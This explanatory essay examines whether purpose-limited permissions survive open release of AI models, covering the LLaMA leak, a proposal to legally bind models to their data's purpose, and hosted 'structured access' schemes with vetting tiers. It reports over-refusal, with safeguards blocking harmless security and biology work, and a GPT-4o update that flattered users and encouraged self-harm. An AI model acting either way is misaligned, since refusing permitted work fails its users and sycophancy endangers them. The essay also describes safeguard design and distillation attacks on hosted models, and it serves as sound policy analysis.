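# Can purpose-limited permissions survive the open release of AI models and datasets?

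## What a purpose-limited permission is, and what open release changes

A purpose-limited permission allows someone to hold or use something only for a stated purpose. Such permissions are common in artificial intelligence (AI). A law may let scientists copy protected works only for research, or a company may give academics a model on condition that they do not build a product on it. Open release means publishing a model or dataset so that anyone can download, copy and change it. Copies then reach people whom nobody has vetted or can observe. Lawyers, engineers and policymakers disagree about what happens to the purpose limit after that.

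### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can therefore write and answer questions). Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) described a noncommercial licence for research uses, with Meta deciding on access case by case. Academics could apply, as could people affiliated with government, civil society organisations and industry research laboratories. Meta argued that few researchers could afford to train models of this size, and that their lack of access was holding back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. It said the restrictions were meant to prevent misuse.

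Successful applicants received the model's weights, the learned numbers that combine with its architecture to form a working AI model. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file.

The restriction held for a week. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, in which users' computers pass files directly to one another, so there was no central server that Meta could have shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then open to the public. When Vice asked about the leak for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny it. Its spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy.

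Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share code and models. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that Meta filed takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl, alleging that most of the copies other users had made of it infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories, but this did not remove the files already on people's own machines.

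Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all". People who respected the rules still had to apply for access, while anyone with bad intentions could download it. On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) introduced Llama 2, which was free for both research and commercial use. By then, IT-Online (2023) reported, Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model. It is hard to tell whether the leak or the demand did more to end the research-only condition. According to Fortune (2023), Meta had already said just after the leak that it would not give up its open research practices.

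### Ways of releasing a model or dataset

A dataset is a collection of texts, images or other records used to train or test a model. Like a model's weights, it is a set of files, and a copy works as well as the original.

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. People send it requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they receive answers but no copy of the model. Open release, by contrast, lets people download the model itself. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download, and note that only some open-weight models are open source. An open source model can be used for any purpose, and experts still dispute whether any restriction on use is compatible with the label. *On the Societal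 Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) likewise counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if its terms restrict use. "Open-weight" is therefore the safer term here, because it describes who can get the weights without implying what uses are allowed.

A gated download falls between the two. The provider gives a full copy to people who pass some check, which can be demanding, as it was meant to be for LLaMA, or very light. *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, from the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes gates that ask only for the user's contact details, and gives the Llama models on Hugging Face as an example. A gate that lets in everyone who fills in a form is close to an open release, except that the provider has a record of who was given access.

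A downstream user is anyone who gets the model or dataset after its first release, directly or through others. Examples include anyone who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent, a company that adapts an open-weight model and sells the result, and that company's customers.

Meta's own releases in 2026 cover most of this range. In April it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from the Llama family. In August it published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, which Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) described as a permissive licence. On 15 October it published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), under a licence it wrote itself.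 According to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), that licence holds users to an acceptable use policy and requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to negotiate a separate agreement. Anyone can download either open-weight model, but only Muse Spark Open has a licence that limits what it can be used for.

### The permissions at issue

Legislatures create research exemptions, which lift a legal duty or ban for scientific research. For instance, the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. An exemption covers anyone who meets its conditions, without an application, but a person who uses the same copies for something else loses its protection.

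Purpose limitation is a principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. An organisation that collects personal data must choose and state its purpose, and may not process the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. The GDPR also applies to any other organisation that later decides why and how to process the data. National authorities such as the CNIL enforce the regulation.

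A developer's licence binds the people who accept it. Many open-weight models come with a behavioural-use licence, which lets people copy and change the model but forbids listed uses. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, requires users to obey trade laws and an acceptable use policy, and to keep a licence notice in every copy they pass on. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 treats anyone who accesses or uses the model as having agreed to it, though whether a court would agree depends on licence law.

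Governments impose dual-use export controls on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military or harmful uses. In the United States, the Department of Commerce may require a licence depending on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. The rules bind both the exporter and anyone who sends the item on to another country. They also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

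Structured access means letting people use a model under controlled conditions without giving them a copy. The provider grants access on terms that bind the account holder. Some providers add a trusted access tier, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get.

These permissions differ in whom they bind once a copy is passed on. A statutory duty can apply to everyone who handles the data or the technology, including people unknown to the original holder, while a contract term applies to the people who agreed to it. Structured access avoids the problem by not passing on a copy, for as long as the provider keeps the weights secure.

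### What it takes to enforce a purpose

Nothing in a file shows what it is being used for. The same LLaMA weights could be used to study toxic language or to run a spam campaign. Anyone who wants to enforce a purpose limit therefore needs to know who has a copy, see what they do with it, and be able to punish them or withdraw their access.

After the leak Meta had very little of this. It had a list of the researchers it had approved but not of anyone else who had the model, and it could not see what people ran on their own computers. By June, according to a letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), people had already used the model to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, which was outside the research Meta had intended. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who wrote the letter, asked how many researchers Meta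 had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to track the model's spread and end use, and whether it had sent takedown notices or cease-and-desist letters. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or a closed environment under its own control instead of distributing the weights.

Providers have many more ways to control how people use a hosted model than an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse and enforcement of usage policies. Developers can also patch or withdraw a hosted model. The paper compares two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, a hosted model, flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model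 downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they have.

The table applies the same test to each type of release. Casper and colleagues are the main source for the hosted and open columns, and the middle column is based largely on what happened to LLaMA.

| What enforcement requires | Hosted model | Gated download | Open release |
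|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing who holds a copy | Yes: only the provider holds one, and it can check who its users are | In part: the provider knows whom it approved, but not whom they passed the files to | No: download sites can count copies, but not follow them |
| Seeing what holders or users do | Yes: requests pass through the provider's servers | No, unless users report or publish their work | No, unless users publish their work or use a hosting company that keeps records |
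| Punishing misuse or withdrawing access | Yes: the provider can close accounts, and change or withdraw the model | In part: the provider can sue people it has identified and refuse them later versions, but cannot recall a copy | Very little: the provider can sue people it manages to identify and ask websites to remove copies, but cannot recall them |

The "yes" entries describe what a provider can do, and not every provider does it. A provider that never checks identities does not know its users, and customers can lie about their purpose or misuse an answer elsewhere. A provider that learns of a lie can still act on it because it controls access.

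Some control also remains after open release, because some companies stand between the developer and the user. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests looking to these companies for information that developers lack. Sites that offer models for download can count the downloads, and companies that run models for others can count queries and users. Seven such companies and platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, and any of them could refuse a customer. But the refused customer could download the weights from Hugging Face and run the model, as Meta advertises, on two Apple desktop computers, where nobody else would see the requests. For gated downloads, the CNIL recommends collecting contact details so that providers can trace reuse. It also suggests putting a digital watermark in the model that could help investigators identify it later, but acknowledges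 that the technique has limits. These measures help to find a person who has broken the terms, but they don't get the copy back.

Withdrawing a model quickly does not help much. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft, unlike Meta, had published the weights on purpose, but it had no more success in getting them back.

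### Legal duty and practical enforcement

Whether a legal duty to keep to the purpose still exists after release is a separate question from whether anyone can enforce it. An approved researcher who passed on the LLaMA files would have broken a licence they had agreed to, so the duty is fairly clear and the difficulty is finding them. Someone who downloaded the files from the torrent had not agreed to any terms. Whether they owed Meta anything depended mostly on whether Meta held copyright in the weights, as it asserted to GitHub, and that question would remain even if Meta had known who they were.

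The provider of a hosted model can close an account under its own terms without proving in court that the user broke any law. Even if Meta could watch every Muse Glimmer user, it would find no breach of a purpose limit, because the Apache licence sets none. Other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply to those users. Muse Spark Open is a harder case. Lambert notes that its licence is untested in court, and expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

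A duty that nobody can enforce against an anonymous user may still matter to a hospital, a university or a listed company, because these organisations can be identified, have legal departments and have something to lose. How much it matters is an empirical question, and probably varies with the kind of permission.

People draw three conclusions from this. Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, propose purpose limitation for models, a legal rule that would bind a trained model to the purpose for which its makers collected the data. Instead of releasing the riskier models, advocates of structured access would keep them on a provider's servers and control who may use them there. Others think that published models should carry no purpose limits, and that the law should pursue people for the harm they do, whatever tool they used.

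## The view that the law should tie a model to its stated purpose

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (January 2024, later revised for a journal), Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers should have to state a model's purpose before training it. That purpose would have to fit the one for which people gave the training data. It would then bind anyone who uses, changes or republishes the model, whether or not they have agreed to a licence. This would include people who download a leaked model, as happened with LLaMA.

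### The depression-detection scenario

The paper's main example is a clinical research group at a public university hospital. Psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings because the group hopes to improve diagnosis and treatment. The group uses this data to train a model that predicts from a voice recording whether the speaker has depression or an anxiety disorder. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume the anonymisation works, so nobody can identify a patient from the dataset or the model's weights.

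An insurance company then wants to know which applicants are likely to become ill. The hospital could sell it the model, which the company could run on recordings from its telephone hotline. Or the hospital could share only the anonymised dataset, and the company could train its own model on it, perhaps mixed with other data. Either way, patients who wanted to help others would have helped an insurer charge them more or turn them away.

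The scenario involves a sale or a private transfer, but if the hospital published the files, every insurer could take either route without asking. Some of this is already happening. In heise online's interview *AI models*, Mühlhoff said personnel departments are looking for exactly such systems. The 2024 paper also cites a newspaper report that UK Biobank, which holds health data donated for medical research, had shared data with insurance companies.

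The American start-up Kintsugi later took a step that resembles the first half of the scenario. According to Kintsugi, its software looks for signs of depression and anxiety in 20 seconds of speech and prompts clinicians to ask further questions. AI Directory reported that on 11 February 2026 the company announced it was closing and would release its voice models to the public. Kintsugi said it did not want its work to "sit on a shelf". Once a model of this kind is published, a recruiter can download it as easily as a clinic can.

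### Two definitions

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote a rule for each of the insurer's routes. Purpose limitation for models allows people to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was meant to serve. This rule would bar the hospital from selling the depression model to the insurer, and the insurer from using it, even as one component of a larger system.

Purpose limitation for training datasets covers the case in which only the data is transferred. Anyone who wants to train a model on a dataset must be able to prove why it was collected, and both the training and the later use of the model must follow that purpose. The insurer could not lawfully train on the recordings, because it would either know that they came from medical research or be unable to show where they came from.

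It is less clear how close the two purposes must be. On the project's website, which has the same title as the paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier require only that a new model's purpose be "compatible" with that of the original data collection. If the insurer used the depression model to offer customers free counselling, that might be compatible with improving psychiatric care, but it is not what the patients agreed to. In the 2024 paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave open whether the purposes must coincide. They reject the GDPR's test of compatibility as far too vague and prefer the approach of the European Health Data Space, an EU law on the reuse of health records. That law lists permitted purposes, such as health research and education, and prohibits others, including decisions on insurance and credit contracts.

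### Harm to people outside the data

Data protection law mostly protects the people whose data an organisation holds, but the main victim in the scenario is an applicant who never gave the hospital a recording. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, a German article that takes account of the final AI Act, make the same point with a model that predicts alcohol abuse from social media activity. Its developers train it on users 1 to 1,000, and anonymising their data does not protect user 1,001 when someone applies the model to her.

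So the patients' consent cannot settle the matter. Each volunteer believes they are deciding about their own recording, but together they create a tool that works on anyone whose voice an insurer can record. Ruschemeier told heise online that no individual can make such a decision for the whole community, and that consent and rights of objection are therefore the wrong instruments.

The patients could reasonably expect their recordings to stay within medicine, and if they don't, fewer people may volunteer for the next study. Purpose limitation could therefore help research as well as restrict it.

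Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think that punishing the insurer only when it misuses the model would come too late. Applicants for a job, a flat or an insurance policy often have to agree to automated assessment or lose their chance. The damage in any single case may be too small to take to court, and it is hard to prove. The German article describes an employer whose hiring system includes a model that predicts the risk of hepatitis B. The system might only produce a yes or no about an interview, without displaying or even storing the hepatitis prediction, so a rejected applicant would have almost no way of discovering what had happened.

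They conclude that merely possessing such a model is a form of power over other people, and that the law should control who gets it and for what purpose. This is the most distinctive part of their argument, and the part that open release challenges most directly, because publishing the weights gives that power to everyone at once.

### The gap they see in existing law

The German article divides the life of a model into training, storage and transfer, and application to a particular person or case. The GDPR covers the collection of patients' data and any training on personal data. It applies again when the insurer analyses a named applicant's voice. In between, it does not cover storing, copying, selling or publishing the model if the weights contain no personal data. Whether weights are anonymous depends on the model and how its developer trained it.

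Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also consider the GDPR's purpose limitation weak even where it applies. The organisation that wants to reuse the data judges for itself whether the new purpose is compatible, and a person's consent can override that judgement. On their reading, a company that buys a dataset can rely on its own new legal basis and is not bound by the seller's original purpose. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they call the principle "often impossible to enforce" against powerful AI models.

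They think the AI Act regulates at the wrong moment. Most of its duties depend on the provider's intended use for an AI system, and it applies when someone puts the system on the market or into service. Software for selecting job applicants counts as high-risk, so a company that turned the depression model into a hiring tool would have to meet the Act's requirements. But the Act does not treat the change from clinical use to hiring as a risk in itself. Providers of high-risk systems must document why the data was originally collected, but the new use does not have to match that purpose. They add that the Act's exemptions for open-source models give developers a reason to publish.

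According to the project's website, there are currently "no effective legal limitations" on reusing trained models for other purposes. That is too strong if it means the insurer could do as it liked, since the GDPR would still require a legal basis for analysing an applicant's voice. The proposal would add an earlier and stricter control, under which the insurer could not hold the model for that purpose at all, even with its applicants' consent.

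### Backward accountability and registration

Under the proposal, anyone who trains or reuses a model would first have to trace the training data to its source, find out why it was collected, and make sure that the model's purpose fits the original one. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this backward accountability. It applies to anonymised data too, from the moment someone starts training on it, and it should prevent responsibility from disappearing as a dataset passes from one user to the next.

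The same person would also have to assess in advance how others might use the model, including in ways its maker never intended. If the assessment found high-risk uses, the developer would have to register the model with a public authority, which would document it in a public database. The hospital's depression model would need to be registered because someone could use it to screen job applicants, even though the hospital has no such plans. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would also expect registration for models that could affect large numbers of people, and for powerful open-source models.

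Developers who want to release such a model openly would have to wait for the authority's decision. The authority could allow publication, with the risk assessment required to appear alongside the model, or order hosted access, open only to users whose purposes fit. Independent researchers could still examine the model for risks to society. The paper says that purpose limitation "does not prevent models from being freely published" and even makes open release more defensible. That holds for models that pose little risk and for those the authority approves. For the rest, the proposal becomes structured access ordered by a regulator. The main reason the paper gives is that hosted access makes the purpose easier to enforce.

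Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not trust developers to decide which purposes are acceptable, because a company could declare a harmless purpose to avoid stricter rules. They want a body under democratic control to draw up a list of permitted uses, and suggest that new bodies or the European Commission's existing AI Office could supervise the scheme. They planned to use a talk at the Oxford Internet Institute in June 2025 to explore how to connect the scheme to the AI Act's database and to develop criteria for when to register a model, monitor it or restrict its purposes.

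### Purpose limits for open data

Mühlhoff has extended the argument to open data, meaning datasets that anyone may download and reuse. He told heise online that open data benefits democracy in many respects, but that AI has suddenly made abusive uses of published data possible. He therefore wants purpose limits on open data, with licences that do not allow completely free use. His argument is moral, and he did not propose wording for such a licence in the interview.

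A licence of this kind could support backward accountability. If the hospital published its recordings with a notice restricting them to psychiatric research, a company that trained on them could hardly claim not to know the original purpose, and an auditor could check the company's use against the notice. The notice would help only while it stayed with the files. If someone removed it and uploaded the recordings again, the next user would have no record of the purpose. Such licences would also be a large change for open data, since many people publish datasets so that others can find uses the publisher did not think of.

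Ruschemeier said that datasets are much harder to regulate than models, which at least require a certain infrastructure and cannot suddenly appear all over the world. She argued that a government in a liberal society has to justify a ban by pointing to a risk, and that it cannot generally infer harm from anonymised data. She suggested concentrating on the largest technology companies, which she said should train only on data whose origin they know and can prove. She was "not particularly hopeful", given how much of the web AI companies have already scraped.

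Her point about infrastructure holds for training a large model from scratch, but not for copying a model that someone else has trained, as LLaMA's first week showed.

### Objections

Large language models do not have a single purpose that the law could tie them to. Recital 99 of the EU AI Act describes large generative models as typical general-purpose models because they "can readily accommodate a wide range of distinctive tasks". Even the existing principle of purpose limitation is disputed when applied to such models. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation, urged the British data protection regulator to refine how it applies the principle to generative AI.

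Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept the consequence of this objection. They argue that general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk should also have limited purposes, which rules out open-ended models in that class. A democratic process would instead list the permitted purposes, users and settings. Their position is consistent but very restrictive. People use such models for thousands of things that no committee would have thought to list, and a developer could no longer publish the weights of one for all lawful uses. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier defend the restriction as proportionate, partly because they see AI's benefits to society as still speculative in most fields and its harms as proven. That assessment was open to dispute in October 2024, and wider use of AI has since made it harder to defend.

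These proposals do not resolve a related problem with the training data. The people who wrote the web pages used to train a language model had millions of different purposes, and training a model was almost never one of them. A strict reading of the rule for datasets would forbid most existing large language models, while a loose one would allow nearly anything. Ruschemeier's demand that large companies prove the origin of their data points towards the strict reading, but a developer cannot work out what purpose a page should serve from knowing where it came from.

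Scientists object that new uses are part of research. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier quote, argued in 2013 that the value of big data lies in patterns nobody foresaw, so nobody can name the use in advance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule does not stop anyone from exploring data. "Basic research" would count as a valid purpose, and a model that comes out of it would need a new review only before someone used it elsewhere. This largely answers the objection for a university group, but it is less help to outsiders who download a published model to try on an unrelated problem, because they would have to show that their work counts as research or ask for a review.

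A researcher writing for HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, found that the purpose limitation principle in data protection law does not hold back innovation, because organisations have enough scope to adapt its requirements to their own projects. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the GDPR for giving organisations that scope and would give it to a public body instead, so the finding may not apply to their stricter version.

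The registry would record models and their makers, but not the people who download a copy anonymously. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier concede that published models are hard to control, and they propose hosted access for the riskier ones. For models that the authority allows onto the open web, or that fall below the registration threshold, they suggest continuous monitoring with tools borrowed from the EU's Digital Services Act, such as transparency duties and trusted organisations that report violations. These tools can detect visible misuse, but not the private use of a downloaded copy.

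The scenario's main target is an insurer, not an anonymous user, and an insurer has an address, a regulator and records that an inspector can demand. Because backward accountability puts the burden of proof on whoever uses a model, the inspector could start with the insurer's system and ask where each part came from, without having followed any copies. This is the best case for the proposal after open release. It depends on inspections frequent and thorough enough to find a component as well hidden as the hepatitis model, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe serious failures to enforce Europe's existing data protection rules.

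Users outside Europe are a harder case. In their German article, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that individual legal systems and national enforcement struggle to handle global technologies. They therefore argue for acting before harm occurs and call for a supervisory body at EU level. Neither step would apply to a foreign company that downloads a model published in Europe and uses it on applicants in its own country. The authority could refuse to allow the open release of a model that has not yet been published, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier offer no answer for models that are already online.

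## The view that access should replace release

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier fall back on hosted access for the models they consider riskiest. Advocates of structured access start with hosted access, arguing that a limit on purpose works only while someone can see how people use the model and can stop misuse. Their approach needs no new law, and AI companies already use it.

### Shevlane's argument

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the approach its name and its first full defence. AI researchers who worried about misuse were mostly debating whether to publish the code, the weights, or only a description of their work. Shevlane wanted them to ask how people should get access to the technology. A file of weights is information that people can read and copy, but on a suitable computer it is also a tool. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information.

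Publishing only part of the information does not limit people to good uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the model for anything, and nobody else could use it at all. Shevlane concluded that no amount of disclosure limits users to good ends. Recipients can also pass the information on, as happened with LLaMA a year later.

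Structured access therefore needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the model, for instance by removing medical texts from the training data so that the model cannot diagnose patients. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and refuse access to anyone who wants it for diagnosis, which Shevlane calls a procedural control. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing these limits by retraining the model or building their own version. Without them, use controls have little effect, because anyone with the weights can train the missing ability back in.

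Procedural controls matter most for purpose-limited permissions. Engineers may be unable to build the difference between two purposes into a model, but a provider can write it into a rule and check whether users obey. For GPT-3, an early large language model, OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could monitor requests, block people who broke the rules and change the rules later. A company with permission to build a mathematics tutor could instruct GPT-3 to decline other questions, and OpenAI could in theory notice if the company later turned the tutor into a general chatbot.

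Shevlane cites an older form of the same idea. Laboratories that print DNA to order already screen requests in case a customer wants to make a biological weapon.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

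The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that flag risky requests. When they flag a request to Fable, an older and weaker model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity questions by default, and Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions. This substitution lowers Fable's test scores. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which covers the previous pair of models, Mythos scored 60.9% on a test of programming tasks and Fable scored 55.8%, though the two were identical apart from their safeguards.

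Anthropic's restriction is a setting on a customer's account. The company can give one account more access than another, and reverse that decision, without changing the model's weights.

### From application to suspension

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a scheme for cybersecurity applicants. Individuals first prove their identity with a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and how they will use the model, which amounts to declaring a purpose. Anthropic places them in one of three tiers.

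| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks to test systems, and writing the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
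| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Higher tiers require stricter evidence. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A firm that tests other people's systems can cite a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a document from a recent job. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

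Under the programme's terms, approved customers may by default use it only on their own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval, and under the standard form of service those clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers could type their own instructions to the model. An approved firm has no copy of the model to pass on, and if it passes on access instead, Anthropic can remove that access.

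Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a bank's security team gets no extra help with biology. Extortion, attacks that cause physical damage and several other uses remain forbidden in every tier.

Anthropic then monitors what people do. By default it keeps their data for 30 days, and people review alerts from its automated systems. It excludes most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers its models, because Bedrock does not yet support this review. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

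A hosted model also needs protection against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on its outputs, often using thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked one well-known distillation technique by stopping new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. This corresponds to Shevlane's reproduction controls. Hosted access works as a safeguard only while nobody steals the weights or publishes a comparable model.

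### How a provider infers purpose

A defender who wants to know whether a flaw is serious may ask for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker would ask in the same words. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason. Its rules forbid any request that states a malicious intent, but competent attackers will not reveal theirs.

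When an honest user and a malicious one send the same request, a filter that checks only the request has to help both or neither. Anthropic chose to block most cybersecurity work on its public models, which hurt honest users. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that it rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, another security specialist, Matt Suiche, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

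The filters have since improved. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing searches for vulnerabilities, and it expected its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often. Its biology safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions. But these gains came from separating safer subjects from dangerous ones. Requests for exploits or simulated attacks still went to a weaker model, whoever made them, because the topic alone does not reveal the purpose.

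Providers therefore assess the user. TechRound quotes OpenAI's explanation that risk "also depends on the user, the trust signals around them" and their level of access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave a related reason for letting only selected organisations use Mythos to secure important software under an earlier scheme. It said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

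One morning, Anthropic's safeguards blocked the work of a security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026), and the company approved the researcher that afternoon after verification. It inferred the researcher's purpose from who they were and what they did for a living.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also considers where the capability might end up. An October 2026 version lists factors that can count against an organisation, including a main business outside defence, an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm, and a legal environment in which someone could compel the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An applicant could be honest about their intentions and still fail on these grounds. In effect, Anthropic is estimating how likely the access is to serve another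 purpose later.

All of this evidence is indirect. An approved employee can turn against their employer, and a gifted newcomer without a track record looks much like an impostor. Someone who writes exploits alone for legitimate research cannot get Red Team Access, since individuals qualify only for Defense Access. Reviewing logs can catch some of the people whom vetting wrongly approved, but it can't help those wrongly rejected, because they never get to show what they would have done.

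Anyone who steals a trusted account gets the access granted to its owner, which is why the programme's rules cover the applicant's own security in such detail. Defense Access customers must already replace the keys that connect their software to the model at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may no longer use long-lived keys.

### OpenAI's schemes for cybersecurity and biology

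OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to AppSec Santa, OpenAI tightened the programme's rules on 30 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic started its own, by restricting GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the checks on individuals, which include government ID and bank-style customer verification. From 1 September 2026, individual members also had to sign in with a passkey held on a physical device. Those who did not comply could still use ChatGPT, but with the same access as everyone else. A provider that can reduce a user's access without closing the account can act on weaker evidence, because the penalty is milder.

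In biology, OpenAI mainly assesses institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI reviews their governance, biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards hinder some researchers with beneficial aims. Assessing institutions suits biology because a laboratory usually has people responsible for biosafety whom OpenAI can ask about, whereas many capable security researchers work on their own.

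Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the programme had only just enrolled its first participants in August 2026, and Fable models still blocked professional questions on biology and drug development. Scientists outside the programme had a lot to lose. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in making many medicines, nearly half of its designs worked across 12 targets, compared with typical success rates of 10 to 15% in the field.

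### Private companies as judges

Under structured access, a company decides whose purposes are legitimate. Reddie (2026), who studies security policy at Berkeley, warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that responsibility is moving from governments to firms, which become "de facto gatekeepers" for strategically important technology. Reddie accepts that companies may have expertise that governments lack, but their commercial incentives do not necessarily match the public interest. A company might favour large customers, or refuse a researcher whose findings could embarrass it. An organisation that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

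Shevlane replies that structured access does not determine who sets the rules. Governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children, and the shops check ages. Similarly, a government could decide which uses of a model need vetting and on what evidence, and leave the checks to the provider. An independent body could also make these decisions. This would bring structured access close to the public list of permitted purposes that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want, but with a way to enforce it.

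Public involvement in access decisions has so far come mostly from the US government. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with US authorities, and it released Mythos 5.1 first to a set of US organisations while discussing wider access with those authorities. This may reassure an American power company, but a European one has no say over either Anthropic or the US government. Shevlane's reply shows that companies don't have to be the ones deciding who gets access, though in most cases they still are.

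### Concentration of power

Critics also say that hosted access concentrates power in a few developers, and that open release would spread it. Shevlane disputes that open release would do so. He uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between the freedom to use a technology and power over how others use it. Open release gives everyone that freedom without giving them power over other users. Many tools also mainly help people who are already powerful. Handcuffs are useful for making arrests only if the law lets you make them, and an employee can't simply use workplace surveillance software on the boss.

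The depression model fits this argument well, because being able to download it helps an employer a great deal and a job applicant not at all. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where a volunteer who maintains free software can use a strong model to fix flaws just as a bank can. Users of a hosted model also currently have no say in its rules, and Shevlane accepts that only a wider system of governance would give them one.

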